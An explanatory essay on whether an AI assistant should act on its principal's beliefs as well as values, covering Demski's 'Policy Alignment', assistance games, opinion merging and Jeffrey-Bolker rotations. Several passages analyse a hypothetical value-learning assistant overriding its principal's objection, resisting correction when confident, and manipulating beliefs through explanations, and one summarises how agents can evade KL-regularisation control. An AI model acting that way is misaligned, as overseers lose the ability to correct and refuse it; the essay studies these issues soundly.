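# Should an AI adopt its principal's prior as well as its utility function?

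## The question and the terms it needs

An AI assistant acts on behalf of a person, its principal. To choose well for that person, it needs a measure of how good the possible outcomes are and an estimate of how likely each action is to bring them about. In proposals from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, the measure usually comes from the principal, and the source of the estimate gets less attention. Commonly, the assistant learns what the principal wants and then relies on its own view of the facts, which may be more accurate. Abram Demski argued against this approach in *Policy Alignment* (2018), because an assistant could learn a person's values perfectly, pursue them using its own beliefs, and still do things the person would not want done. Demski proposed that the assistant work from the person's beliefs as well.

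The two approaches recommend different actions only where the two sets of beliefs differ, so a good deal turns on why they differ.

### Probabilities, utilities and evidence

Decision theorists describe an agent by two functions. The utility function U gives each outcome a number for how good the agent holds it to be. The probability function P gives each proposition a number between 0 and 1 for how likely the agent takes it to be. The expected utility of an action a is the average utility of its possible outcomes s, each weighted by its probability if the agent takes that action:

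EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) · U(s)

An agent maximises expected utility if it always picks an action for which this sum is highest. P_H and U_H denote the principal's probabilities and utility function, and P_A denotes the assistant's own probabilities.

The standard justification for describing a person this way is a family of theorems by von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, Jeffrey and Bolker. They show that if someone's preferences obey certain axioms of rationality, a utility function can represent them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reviews these theorems and describes how real people break the axioms. People's choices shift with the wording of the options, losses weigh more than equal gains, and people misjudge very high and very low probabilities. So P_H and U_H describe an idealized person. The question about priors already arises for that person,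 which is a good reason to start with the idealized case.

An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it starts from, before the evidence under discussion. When it learns some evidence E, it conditions on it, replacing its probability for each proposition A with

P(A | E) = P(A and E) / P(E)

A Bayesian agent updates by discarding every possibility that the evidence excludes and scaling up the probabilities of the rest so that they again add to 1. The result is the posterior, which serves as the prior for the next piece of evidence. For a single hypothesis, it is easier to work with odds, which are the probability that the hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false. The agent multiplies its prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by the probability of the evidence if it is false.

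### Learning what the principal wants

Value learning is the approach in which the assistant infers U_H and then maximises its expectation under P_A. The forum post *What is ambitious value learning?* describes the fullest version, in which the AI learns an explicit utility function from human behaviour and then maximises it. The aim is to exceed human performance. An assistant that imitated its principal would copy the principal's factual mistakes, whereas one that had inferred the principal's goals could pursue them more capably. The post makes very strong assumptions, including unlimited computing power and the ability to put a person in any simulated environment, with fake memories, to see what they do.

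The best-developed formal setting for such learning is the assistance game. Alan Fern and colleagues studied a version of it in 2014, and *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the formulation that most later work builds on. A human and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ. The parameter and the starting state are drawn from a distribution P_0, and only the human sees θ. At each step, both observe the state, act, and see each other's actions. The robot tries to satisfy the human's desires without adopting them as its own, so if it learns that the human wants coffee, it tries to get the human coffee but does not want any itself. Because the shared reward depends on θ, the robot gains by learning θ and the human gains by teaching the robot.

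One of their examples shows how the teaching works. The human can make two items, and the robot can make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. The items are paperclips, worth θ each, and staples, worth 1 − θ each. Suppose θ is 0.52, a very slight preference for paperclips. Working alone, the human would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. But a robot that interprets this as the choice of someone working alone learns only that θ is above one half. If it began with all values of θ equally likely, its best estimate is now 0.75, so it makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to this human. If the human had made one of each, worth 0.04 less than two paperclips, the robot would have inferred indifference and made 50 of each, worth 50. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general point that acting as one would alone is often a poor way to teach.

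For years researchers solved assistance games only in toy settings. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) scaled them up to building houses in Minecraft, where the assistant does not know which of more than 10^400 possible structures the human has in mind. In simulation, a model of a human builder working alone completed about 71% of the target house with 200 placing and breaking actions. With the assistant, the pair completed about 80%, and the human model needed only 158 actions. Real players also needed fewer actions with the assistant. Assistance games remain a research programme, because developers of today's general-purpose assistants mostly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards the responses that human raters prefer.

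Oddly, the question about priors cannot come up in these games. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues stipulate that both players know P_0 and the rule by which actions change the world. The only thing the human knows that the robot does not is θ. In the Minecraft game, for example, both players agree on what happens when a block breaks. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explicitly follows the earlier literature in adopting a P_0 that both players know. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) lets the human and assistant each see things the other does not, but still scores their joint behaviour by a single expected reward. Their private observations can make their beliefs diverge, but they start from the same prior. If P_A and P_H are the same function, maximising expected U_H under P_A is the same as maximising it under P_H.

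### Two rules and one plan

Let the functions differ, and there are two rules to choose between:

- **Value learning:** take the action with the highest Σ P_A(s | a) · U_H(s).
- **Policy alignment:** take the action with the highest Σ P_H(s | a) · U_H(s).

Suppose an assistant can carry out a plan for its principal. The principal's utility is 10 if the plan succeeds, −20 if it fails, and 0 if the assistant does nothing. If the plan succeeds with probability p, its expected utility is 10p − 20(1 − p), or 30p − 20, so the assistant should act when p is above 2/3.

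The assistant puts the chance of success at 0.9, which makes the plan worth 9 − 2 = +7. The principal puts it at 0.2, which makes the plan worth 2 − 16 = −14. A value-learning assistant therefore goes ahead and a policy-aligned one does not, even though they agree completely about what the principal wants. Inaction forgoes an expected gain of 7 if the assistant's estimate is well founded, while action brings an expected loss of 14 if the principal's is.

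Before choosing whose probability to use, one should ask why the two differ. The assistant may simply have more information. Suppose both began at 0.2, and the assistant has since run a test that comes out positive 72% of the time for plans that would succeed and 2% of the time for plans that would fail. The result was positive, so the likelihood ratio is 72/2 = 36. The principal's odds on success are 1 to 4, and multiplying them by 36 gives 9 to 1, or a probability of 0.9. Once P_H is updated on the test result, the principal's own beliefs put the plan at +7 and both rules recommend it.

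An AI can therefore act on its principal's beliefs without acting on the principal's ignorance. Demski makes the same point about policy alignment, where the assistant uses P_H but will mostly behave as if P_H had already been updated on a great deal of evidence.

Now suppose there was no test. Both have read the same records of earlier plans, but the assistant thinks this plan resembles the successes and the principal thinks it resembles the failures. Conditioning P_H on everything the assistant has seen leaves it at 0.2. The two disagree because their priors differ, so the two rules still give different answers.

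The two kinds of dispute are harder to separate than the arithmetic suggests, because the likelihood ratio also depends on someone's probability function. A principal who suspects that the test comes out positive 72% of the time whatever the plan's merits has a ratio of 1, and stays at 0.2 after seeing the same result. In *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, Nielsen and Stewart give a case in which two people reason correctly from the same news and their probabilities move further apart. Two polling experts put a party's chance of winning an election at 5/12 and 7/12. Both then learn who won each party's primary. The first expert, who had thought the party's nominee was its weaker candidate, drops to 1/3, and the second, who had thought she was the strongest in the race, rises to 2/3.

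So the way to sort a disagreement is to condition P_H, with the principal's own reading of what the evidence means, on all that the assistant has observed. Whatever gap is left belongs to the priors. (The bare fact that the assistant arrived at 0.9 may also move the principal, if the principal expects the assistant's probabilities to be the more accurate; this is deference, and it too depends on what P_H contains.)

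### When shared evidence closes the gap

If an assistant and its principal start with different priors but keep observing the same world, their probabilities often converge. A theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962 gives conditions under which they must expect this to happen. If two agents observe the same endless stream of data, and neither rules out anything that the other holds possible, then each assigns probability 1 to their opinions merging. This means that the largest difference between their probabilities, over all future events, shrinks towards zero. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, sums this up as agreement among all rational and "not too opinionated" agents, given enough common data. Each agent multiplies its prior odds by the likelihood ratios of the evidence, and as evidence accumulates, these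 ratios eventually outweigh the prior odds, unless those odds were zero, since zero times anything is zero.

This can take a long time. QuantEcon's lecture *Merging of Opinions* simulates two people forecasting tosses of a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. Before the first toss, a sceptic gives heads a probability of about 0.11 and an optimist gives it about 0.89. After 600 tosses, their forecasts for the next toss differ by about 0.01, but their probabilities for events involving the whole sequence of future tosses can still differ by as much as 0.23. In 80 further runs, with each coin's chance of heads drawn from the sceptic's prior, this largest difference still averaged 0.30 after 2,000 tosses.

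For a decision, it matters when the two start to recommend the same act. If both are offered the plan's stakes on the next toss, +10 for heads and −20 for tails, the sceptic declines from the start and the optimist accepts. If heads come up at a steady 65%, the optimist's probability falls to 2/3 at the 120th toss, and both decline only after that. Waiting that long is tolerable with coins, but few principals would want to sit through 120 trials of a plan that loses twice as much when it fails as it gains when it succeeds.

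The condition about ruling things out is also more demanding than it sounds. In QuantEcon's example of failure, two agents are certain that a coin has different biases, 0.30 and 0.75, and no run of tosses changes either agent's mind. Nielsen and Stewart argue that agents can violate the theorem's condition without being irrational, and that the condition assumes a great deal of agreement from the start. When the possibilities form a continuum, no prior can give positive probability to every one of them. Nielsen and Stewart also stress that the result concerns what each agent expects. An agent can be certain of merging and still fail to merge if its prior gave no weight to the actual world. An assistant and a human could easily be in this position, since the assistant may take seriously hypotheses that the human has never conceived of.

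Even where the condition holds, some disagreements remain after all the evidence is in. The theorem assumes that observations eventually settle every question at issue, but they may never settle what would have happened had the plan not gone ahead, or whether an animal that behaves as if in pain feels anything. Nielsen and Stewart show with a small example how such a question can create disagreement about others. Two people give some event G probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, and both regard a certain coin as fair and unconnected with G. They agree that the probability of G and heads either both happening or both not happening is one half. After the coin lands heads, their probabilities for this become 0.1 and 0.9, and they stay that way if nobody can ever find out about G.

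Other questions have observable answers that arrive too late. Under one hypothesis, a plan works indefinitely; under another, it works for ten years and then collapses. Nine good years are equally likely under both, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and the record neither changes the odds between the hypotheses nor resolves a disagreement about the eleventh year.

Some decisions come only once or cannot be undone. When there is time to check, it matters much less whose beliefs the assistant uses. Suppose a conclusive test with no downside would let the assistant act only if the plan is going to succeed. By the assistant's probabilities, testing first is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, against 7 for going ahead at once. By the principal's, it is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2, against 0 for doing nothing. The gain is 2 in both cases, so the assistant would run the test under either rule, even if testing itself reduced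 expected utility by any amount less than 2. In Demski's case of conflicting priors, the assistant has to decide now, with no time to test the hypotheses on which P_A and P_H differ. Given all the evidence, the plan looks very good by P_A and very bad by P_H.

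## The argument for acting on the principal's beliefs

*Policy Alignment* grew out of a conversation in which Demski told Stuart Armstrong, who studies how machines could infer human values, that learning a person's utility function was not enough, and Armstrong asked for specific examples. The post gives some and sketches an alternative that came out of a discussion with Andrew Critch. Demski first called the alternative "policy approval" and renamed it "policy alignment" at Wei Dai's suggestion. Dai also asked whether probabilities are objective or only express how much a person cares about each possible world.

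### Where preferences about actions come from

Demski's opening premise is that a perfectly coherent principal wants a helper to do the things the principal prefers it to do. Assuming coherence sets aside irrationality and limited thinking time for now. One commenter disputed even this seemingly obvious premise. They wanted an assistant that does whatever leaves them happiest with the state of the world afterwards, rather than what they think they would prefer.

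Most people would want that too. But nobody can see the outcome when choosing, so the assistant has to estimate it with some probability function, and the commenter doesn't say which one. Demski treats utility as the target and expected utility as the proxy that an agent has to use in its place, and a bad prior makes expected utility a bad proxy.

The next premise is that a coherent principal's preferences over the assistant's actions come from P_H and U_H jointly. Someone who wants an assistant to sell their shares today usually wants this because they expect the price to fall and would rather have the money, not because they care about selling itself. If they expected the price to rise, the same desire for money would make them want the assistant to keep the shares.

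The principal's preferences among actions depend on both U_H and P_H, so an assistant that keeps U_H and discards P_H can rank actions differently from the principal. A value-learning assistant can model P_H in great detail, but it doesn't use P_H to choose actions, so it can knowingly do something the principal does not want.

Demski grants that a value learner has good reason to filter some things out of human behaviour, such as short-sighted choices that people regret. Demski finds it much less obvious that an assistant should separate beliefs from preferences just to discard the beliefs.

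### The formula

Let e be the assistant's epistemic state, meaning everything it has observed and worked out so far, and let R(e) be the action it takes in that state. *Policy Alignment* defines what the principal would like the assistant to do as

R(e) = argmax_a Σ_s P_H(s | R(e) = a) · U_H(s)

The assistant should choose the action that, if taken "in epistemic state e", has the highest expected utility under the principal's utility function U_H and probabilities P_H. If the principal reasons about what an action would cause, a causal version of the probability replaces the conditional one. An assistant has no direct access to either function, so it can only approximate this choice, and Demski calls any attempt to do so "policy alignment". This rule depends only on the ranking that P_H and U_H produce together, so the assistant doesn't need to work out which part of a preference is belief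 and which is value.

The condition R(e) = a describes the response to one epistemic state. A policy gives a response for every epistemic state, so the principal can evaluate it without ever learning which state the assistant is in. Suppose that only the assistant will see the test result for the earlier plan. Under P_H, the probability that the plan is good and the test positive is 0.2 × 0.72 = 0.144, and the probability that the plan is bad and the test positive is 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016. Going ahead only after a positive result is therefore worth 10 × 0.144 − 20 × 0.016 = +1.12, compared with −14 for always going ahead and 0 for never going ahead.

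So the principal wants the assistant to go ahead after a positive result, even though the principal never sees that result and still puts the chance of success at 0.2. An assistant that then goes ahead is following the policy the principal ranks highest, although to an outsider it may seem to have overruled the principal.

Dividing 1.12 by 0.16, the probability of a positive result, gives 7, which is what the plan would be worth to a principal who had seen the result. In ordinary cases like this one, choosing a policy by P_H gives the same result as updating P_H on the assistant's evidence and then choosing an act. The two methods give different results when someone predicts the assistant's response and acts on the prediction, as in the thought experiment of counterfactual mugging.

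Demski's value learner uses the same formula with P_A in place of P_H, so it also chooses a whole policy, and it knows U_H exactly from the start. Its behaviour therefore cannot result from a poor decision theory or a mistake about what the principal values.

### A plan with no time to test it

Demski's most practical example is a clash of priors over a plan that there is no time to test. As before, the plan's probability of success is 0.9 under P_A and 0.2 under P_H. Nobody is predicting the assistant's choice, so the choice affects nothing beyond the plan.

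The value-learning assistant carries out the plan. It may predict the principal's exact objection, but it treats the objection as information about the principal's beliefs, P_H, and chooses by its own, P_A. The policy-aligned assistant doesn't carry out the plan, even though it thinks the plan would probably succeed.

Demski concedes that a value-learning assistant would have its own reasons to set up safeguards against this situation, because people want to be involved in big decisions about their future and U_H includes that wish. But Demski still holds that once the situation arises, the policy-aligned assistant does the right thing.

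That needs some defence, because P_H may well be less accurate than P_A. If nine in ten such plans succeed, the policy-aligned assistant has given up an expected gain of 7. A possible defence is that the person deciding whether to switch the assistant on can compare the two designs only by P_H. Judged that way, the policy-aligned design never does worse, because it picks whatever ranks highest under P_H and U_H. The value learner likewise never does worse when judged by P_A. Demski counts it as an advantage that a policy-aligned assistant provably does what a coherent principal would want. The proof is very short and doesn't guarantee good outcomes, but it gives the principal a reason to accept the assistant.

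The two assistants also respond differently to opposition. *Policy Alignment* points out that a value learner can always resist people if it is confident enough that its plan is good and that their opposition is irrational. A policy-aligned assistant can be equally confident in the plan and still conclude that people would prefer it to be corrigible, meaning that it lets them correct it or switch it off. It could also conclude that they would not, so corrigibility isn't guaranteed. Demski suggests biasing the assistant so that it would need a lot of evidence before deciding that people did not want it to be corrigible in a particular case.

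### The winning lottery number

Rohin Shah, who then wrote a weekly newsletter on alignment research, argued with Demski at length in the comments and repeated one of the complaints in *Alignment Newsletter #13* (Shah, 2018). Shah summarized the post, in a self-described strawman, as arguing for imitation learning over inverse reinforcement learning. In imitation learning an AI copies what a person does, while in inverse reinforcement learning it infers the goals behind the person's actions and pursues those. The two differ when the AI and the human know different things. Shah thought the preference for imitation was wrong, but said a misunderstanding was likely.

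In Shah's example, an assistant that knows the winning lottery number should buy the ticket, even if the principal objects because they don't know the assistant has this information. It would be better for the assistant to explain first, but Shah supposed that it couldn't, perhaps because it had found the number by running a very complex simulation of the world.

Demski's answer depends on whether the principal thinks the assistant is calibrated, meaning that the things it calls 90% likely happen about 90% of the time. A principal who thinks the assistant is calibrated about lottery tickets will like the policy of buying a ticket when the assistant is confident it will win, so a policy-aligned assistant buys it, but a principal who thinks the assistant is miscalibrated has no reason to want the purchase.

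A principal needs very little trust in an assistant to want it to buy a lottery ticket it is confident will win. Suppose a ticket costs 1, the jackpot is 1,000,000, and any given number has one chance in ten million of winning. A ticket with a randomly chosen number has an expected value of 0.1 − 1 = −0.9. But if the principal thinks there is one chance in a thousand that an assistant this confident has found the winning number, the ticket's expected value is about +999. The ticket breaks even if the principal puts that chance at about one in a million.

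The principal needs to trust the assistant's judgement far more in the case of the untested plan. Suppose the principal would assign the plan a 0.9 probability of success if that judgement were sound and 0.2 if it were not. The plan is worth trying at a probability of 2/3, and the average of the two figures, weighted by the principal's confidence in the assistant, reaches that level only if the principal is at least two-thirds sure the judgement is sound. Intuitions about the lottery are therefore a poor guide to cases in which a wrong guess does a lot of harm.

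If the principal gives the assistant no credence at all, a policy-aligned assistant that has the winning number leaves the ticket unbought, and the principal loses a fortune. Demski anticipated the reply that a helpful AI would buy the ticket however deluded people thought it was. Demski answered that such an AI would not be corrigible, and that it makes no sense from a human point of view to build an AI that acts in ways people have good reason to believe are unreliable. Shah replied that the mention of unreliability suggested an AI that was failing to optimise the utility function correctly. Shah thought an AI that did optimise the true function probably wouldn't be corrigible, which seemed fine in theory.

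The example is persuasive largely because of the word "knows". Readers learn from the story that the assistant is right, but the principal cannot see this. A developer also cannot install the rule "buy when you know the number". The nearest available rule is "buy when P_A for the number is above some level", which a wrongly confident assistant will also follow. Whether that rule is good depends on how often confident assistants are wrong, and the principal has to judge that by P_H.

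### A true prior that nobody can justify

Shah first read Demski as claiming that an AI which perfectly optimised your true utility function would still not be aligned with you. Demski amended the claim to be about an AI that optimises that function in expectation, according to some prior. Shah then proposed a milder summary, that optimising a utility function is hard even when you know it. Demski agreed but thought the summary could mislead, because it suggests that an assistant whose prior magically matched the actual universe would be perfectly aligned.

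Demski did not want to count that assistant as aligned. If its prior happens to be true but the assistant cannot justify it, people have no reason to trust the assistant. They might reasonably conclude that it is overconfident and want to shut it down. If the assistant could explain, in terms people understand, why the prior must be right, it would count as aligned in the post's sense.

Shah replied that if someone could magically give an AI the true prior and the true utility function, he "would be happy and say we were done", with or without an explanation.

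Shah and Demski use the word "aligned" differently. For Shah, it is enough that the assistant will in fact do well by the principal, whereas Demski wants a good argument for trusting that it will. The difference has little effect on what anyone should build, since Shah did not think the magical version could be built in practice. Shah even favoured approaches like policy alignment, because the right utility function would be hard to learn and errors could be catastrophic, and remained confused mainly about the theory. Without magic, a developer who wants to install the true prior has to pick one and needs grounds for thinking it is true, which is the kind of justification Demski asks for.

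### Whether the assistant could ever outdo its principal

It is unclear how an assistant that must use the principal's beliefs could be better at a task than the principal. Shah's usual answer was that an AI that maximises expected value has better estimates of what will happen, but policy alignment seems to rule that answer out. Another commenter argued more bluntly that someone who wanted such an assistant could simply give it orders, and that the point of a smarter assistant is that it can do things its user would never have thought of.

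Demski's first reply in *Policy Alignment* is that the assistant can search. People do not see everything that follows from their beliefs. Suppose a dispatcher knows the driving time between every pair of twenty stops. The stops can be visited in about 2.4 × 10^18 orders, too many for the dispatcher to compare. An assistant that finds the fastest order uses only the dispatcher's beliefs, but finds a route the dispatcher would have missed.

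The assistant will also use an algorithm's probabilities if the principal trusts that algorithm more than their own judgement, since the principal would prefer this. The trust can be conditional. For example, a principal might trust a weather model only if it has beaten the local forecast for a year, which the assistant can check. Demski gives the example of a planning program. If a manager can state everyday work problems precisely and trusts the program to solve them as intended, the manager will want the assistant to run it and report the answers. If the manager expects it to find plans that meet the letter of the problem but cause trouble elsewhere, the assistant will not use it. Demski admits that people can easily be wrong about which programs to trust.

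One commenter doubted that the assistant would report its answers. The assistant evaluates actions by the principal's present beliefs, and by those beliefs any particular string of symbols is probably wrong, so "tell me this string" looks like a poor action. One could count "tell me the right answer" as an action, but then it is unclear why "do the right thing" should not count too, which would bring back the powerful optimisation that the proposal was meant to avoid. Demski promised to try to write up a proof that the assistant could do what was claimed.

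The formula partly answers this, because it evaluates the string as a response to an epistemic state that includes the fact that a trusted search has just produced that string. The instruction "do the right thing" describes a successful outcome but gives the assistant no procedure for achieving it, whereas "run this planner and report its output" gives a procedure that the principal can judge by its record.

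This works as long as the principal can form an opinion about the procedure. *Policy Alignment* concedes that a complete policy is far too big for that. The assistant's epistemic state may be an enormous stream of data, parts of which no human could understand, and P_H may give no guidance on how to respond to it. Demski suggests that the assistant choose among compact descriptions of policies, such as computer programs, but admits that this isn't entirely satisfactory. A short program can still be baffling, and it is unclear what it would mean to represent a policy correctly in terms a human understands.

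Shah also worried that if the assistant outdoes the principal by explaining a plan the principal would otherwise have rejected, the explanation changes the principal's beliefs, so the assistant is aligned to something it can manipulate. The danger is real if the assistant aims at whatever the principal will believe later. It is smaller if the assistant evaluates the explanation by what the principal believes now, since most people, asked beforehand, would approve of an assistant that tells them true and relevant things and would object to one that says whatever gets them to agree. A principal who cannot tell the two kinds of assistant apart in practice still depends on the assistant having understood this preference correctly.

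### Would a value learner make the switch by itself?

If people want an AI to act on human beliefs, U_H should include that wish. A value learner would then discover it and adopt policy alignment on its own, making the proposal unnecessary. Demski doubted this but was not sure. There could certainly be simple agents whose beliefs a value learner would never decide to act on, even while cooperating with them. But human preferences may call for cooperation even when the AI expects cooperating to do net harm.

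People usually want the assistant to use their beliefs because they expect better results that way, just as the shareholder wants to sell because they expect the price to fall. Such a preference depends on P_H. An assistant that learns only U_H learns which results the principal would consider better, then uses P_A to conclude that acting on its own beliefs is the way to get them.

Some people also mind being overruled, whatever the results, and that dislike does belong in U_H. Suppose being overruled lowers the principal's utility by 5. Under P_A, going ahead with the disputed plan is then worth 7 − 5 = +2, so the value learner still goes ahead. If the reduction were 8, it would hold back. But if the plan's stakes were ten times larger, its value under P_A before the reduction would be 70, far more than either 5 or 8. Unless people's dislike of being overruled grows in proportion to the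 stakes, it restrains the assistant mostly in minor matters.

A value learner might also follow P_H for strategic reasons, because people who distrust it can switch it off. This reason lasts only as long as they can do so, and most principals would hope for deference that lasts longer.

### Acting on the assistant's beliefs but asking first

One commenter on *Policy Alignment* expected policy alignment to have plenty of counterexamples of its own. If forced to choose a design immediately, the commenter said, they would take a compromise in which the assistant maximises human utility according to its own beliefs, but asks for clarification when its choice diverges too far from what policy alignment would recommend. Demski agreed that counterexamples to policy alignment would be easy to find, but thought they would be easier to find for value learning.

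The compromise is appealing because it lets the assistant do ordinary work, where the two rules mostly agree, and bring the principal the cases where they differ. But the assistant must still learn what the principal believes, because it has to calculate both answers to notice a difference.

Someone also has to decide how much divergence to allow. A natural measure is how much the principal would expect to lose, under P_H, if the assistant followed its own choice. For the disputed plan, that loss is 14, so the assistant asks first if the threshold is 10 and goes ahead without asking if it is 20. The threshold limits the principal's expected loss on any single decision, but not the total over many decisions that each fall just below it.

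In Demski's case there is no time to run an experiment, but there may well be time to ask the principal. The principal might listen to the assistant's reasons, still think the plan will probably fail, and say no. If the assistant then drops the plan, it has behaved as a policy-aligned assistant would. If it treats the reply only as evidence about U_H, which it already knew, it learns nothing and goes ahead. The term "asking for clarification" doesn't fit this case, because the principal's wishes were never unclear.

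So the compromise must treat a refusal as binding. It then comes very close to a policy-aligned assistant that speaks up whenever it thinks its principal is passing up something valuable, as most principals would want it to. The two still differ when nobody answers, or when the divergence is too small to be worth a question. In those cases, the compromise falls back on P_A and policy alignment on P_H. For low-stakes, reversible actions, it may be sensible to let the assistant use its own judgement, and a principal who thinks so already ranks that policy highest. For a plan like the disputed one, a principal who can't be reached has little reason to want P_A as the default.

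### What if the assistant misjudges its principal?

A policy-aligned assistant has to estimate its principal's P_H and U_H using its own probabilities, P_A. Demski considers whether this could lead to the same large disagreement again, and says the concern is "qualitatively less". The assistant uses P_A only to work out what the principal believes and wants. If it knows that people would strongly disagree with a plan, it will not carry the plan out, whereas a value learner would. Policy alignment goes wrong only if the assistant's estimate of P_H and U_H is bad.

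An assistant that tries to act on its principal's beliefs can still do what the value learner does if it estimates those beliefs badly. Suppose it is 80% sure that the principal, given all the evidence, would share its view of the disputed plan. It gives a 20% chance to the truth, which is that the principal would still put the probability of success at 0.2. Averaging the plan's expected utility under the two views gives 0.8 × 7 − 0.2 × 14 = +2.8, so the assistant goes ahead with a plan that the principal thinks will probably fail.

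The mistakes differ in how people can correct them. If the principal objects in time, the policy-aligned assistant learns that its estimate was wrong and stops. The value learner already expected the objection, so it has no reason to change course. An assistant can also check its guesses about what its principal will approve by asking, often within minutes, but it may have to wait years to see whether it was right about a plan's effects. This advantage depends on the principal hearing about the plan and understanding it well enough to object.

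Acting on the principal's beliefs also helps less with real people than with the coherent principal the argument assumes. Mindermann and Armstrong proved that a person's behaviour cannot be uniquely decomposed into goals and a method of planning. The same actions could be a competent pursuit of one goal or an incompetent pursuit of another, and watching the person in more environments does not settle which. Policy alignment avoids some of this problem by aiming at preferences over actions instead of goals. But as Demski acknowledges, real people's beliefs are probably incoherent too, so the assistant still has to decide which parts of P_H are real and which are mistakes, much as a value learner must with U_H.

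Another commenter feared that policy alignment would be especially vulnerable to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once someone optimises it hard. Suppose, for example, that a thousand plans are equally valuable to the principal, and the assistant estimates each plan's value with an independent, normally distributed error. The plan that looks best will on average look about 3.2 standard deviations better than it is. With ten plans the figure is about 1.5, and with a million about 4.9. The search that was supposed to let the assistant outdo its principal therefore also tends to select the plans the assistant most overrates. A value learner has the same problem with its estimate of U_H, so this doesn't favour one rule over the other, but it does weaken Demski's reply about search.

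Results on a related method suggest that the problem is serious. Developers often train an AI to earn reward while penalising it for straying from a trusted policy. The penalty, called KL regularisation, grows as the AI's behaviour becomes less probable under that policy. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) finds that the penalty no longer reliably controls an advanced agent when the AI has only a Bayesian model that predicts the trusted policy. In a new kind of situation, a cautious predictor should assign some probability to many behaviours, especially simple ones. According to the paper, policies that earn nearly the maximum reward are simple in the sense that a short program can describe them. The predictor therefore leaves them some probability, which the agent can exploit.

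The penalty is small because it is logarithmic. If the predictor assigns a behaviour a probability of one in a thousand, an agent that adopts it with certainty incurs a penalty of about 6.9. At one in a million, the penalty is still only about 13.8, which a large enough reward outweighs.

Cohen and colleagues' agent pursues its own reward and treats the human model as a restraint, while a policy-aligned assistant tries to satisfy the human model itself, so their work did not test policy alignment. But it is still dangerous for a policy-aligned assistant to rely on a model's guesses about people in situations unlike any in the model's data, and a capable assistant will come up with plans that create such situations. A sensible principal would want the assistant to search less widely in those situations or to ask more often, and a policy-aligned assistant would do so if it had estimated that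 wish correctly.

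## Why choices alone do not separate beliefs from values

A value-learning assistant has to learn U_H without adopting P_H. Its most obvious evidence is the principal's choices, since a coherent principal's choices follow from P_H and U_H together. But other pairs of functions, some with very different beliefs, lead to the same choices. This holds even if the principal is perfectly rational and the assistant knows every choice the principal would ever make.

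### Ranking propositions

The problem is easiest to see in the version of decision theory that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey set out in *The Logic of Decision*. Jeffrey does not divide the world into actions, states and outcomes. Everything an agent has beliefs or preferences about is a proposition, such as "it rains" or "I get wet", and an act is a proposition the agent can make true. Each proposition A has a probability P(A) and a utility U(A), which is the average utility of the ways A could be true, weighted by how likely each is given A. If A and B cannot both be true, then

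U(A or B) = [P(A)U(A) + P(B)U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

The agent ranks propositions by U, preferring those with higher values. In *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, Bolker (1967) gave a theorem on when a ranking of propositions comes from a pair of probability and utility functions, and restated another on how far the ranking determines those functions.

An agent's choices do not completely separate its beliefs from its values. Vladimir Nesov gave a short explanation in *Bayesian Utility* (2009). Let Q(A) = P(A)U(A), the probability of A times its utility. By the formula above, Q adds up over mutually exclusive propositions just as P does, and U(A) is Q(A)/P(A). So the two additive measures P and Q fully determine the agent's preferences.

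The mathematician Scott Garrabrant turned this into a picture. Each proposition is an arrow from the origin, with P(A) as its horizontal coordinate and Q(A) as its vertical one. Laying the arrows of two exclusive propositions end to end gives the arrow for their combination. The utility of a proposition is the slope of its arrow, so the agent prefers arrows that point further anticlockwise. Stretching, slanting or turning the whole picture changes the coordinates, and with them the probabilities and utilities. The arrows still keep their order, and the agent keeps all their preferences, as long as the picture is not flipped into its mirror image and every arrow still points somewhere to the right.

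In symbols, the new coordinates are mixtures of the old ones:

P'(A) = cQ(A) + dP(A) = P(A)(cU(A) + d)

Q'(A) = aQ(A) + bP(A)

Dividing the second by the first gives the new utility:

U'(A) = (aU(A) + b) / (cU(A) + d)

To check that the order survives, subtract the new utilities of two propositions:

U'(A) − U'(B) = (ad − bc)(U(A) − U(B)) / [(cU(A) + d)(cU(B) + d)]

If ad − bc is positive and cU(A) + d is positive for every A, the difference keeps its sign. For the new probabilities to total 1, cU + d must also equal 1 for the proposition that is certain to be true. When c is 0, the probabilities stay the same and only the unit and zero point of utility change, which is harmless and allowed by every version of the theory. When c is not 0, beliefs and values change together, which is called a Jeffrey-Bolker rotation.

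### Three states, two people

Suppose there are three equally likely states, with utilities 0, 1 and 2. Setting a = 1, b = 0, c = 1/2 and d = 1/2 changes the probabilities to 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and the utilities to 0, 1 and 4/3. The table lists every event made from these states, from least to most preferred.

| Event | P | U | P' | U' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| worst | 1/3 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 |
| worst or middle | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
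| middle | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| worst or best | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 | 1 |
| any of the three | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| middle or best | 2/3 | 3/2 | 5/6 | 6/5 |
| best | 1/3 | 2 | 1/2 | 4/3 |

Both columns of utilities put the events in the same order, including the three-way tie, so no choice between these events could distinguish the two different people the columns seem to describe. The first person has no idea which state to expect and cares as much about getting from middle to best as from worst to middle. The second is an optimist who thinks the best state is three times as likely as the worst, but cares only a third as much about getting from middle to best as from worst to middle.

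Other values of c describe other people. In this example, c can take any value between −1 and 1, which allows the best state any probability between 0 and 2/3. The middle state's probability is always 1/3 because its utility equals the overall average.

Choices still rule out many combinations of beliefs and values. *Bayesian Utility* points out that an agent who thinks A and B equally likely and prefers A to B must also prefer "A or C" to "B or C", where C excludes both. So someone who prefers A to B but "B or C" to "A or C" cannot think A and B equally likely, and no rotation will make them equally likely. This could happen if C is bad and B is much more likely than A, because C is then less likely given "B or C" than given "A or C".

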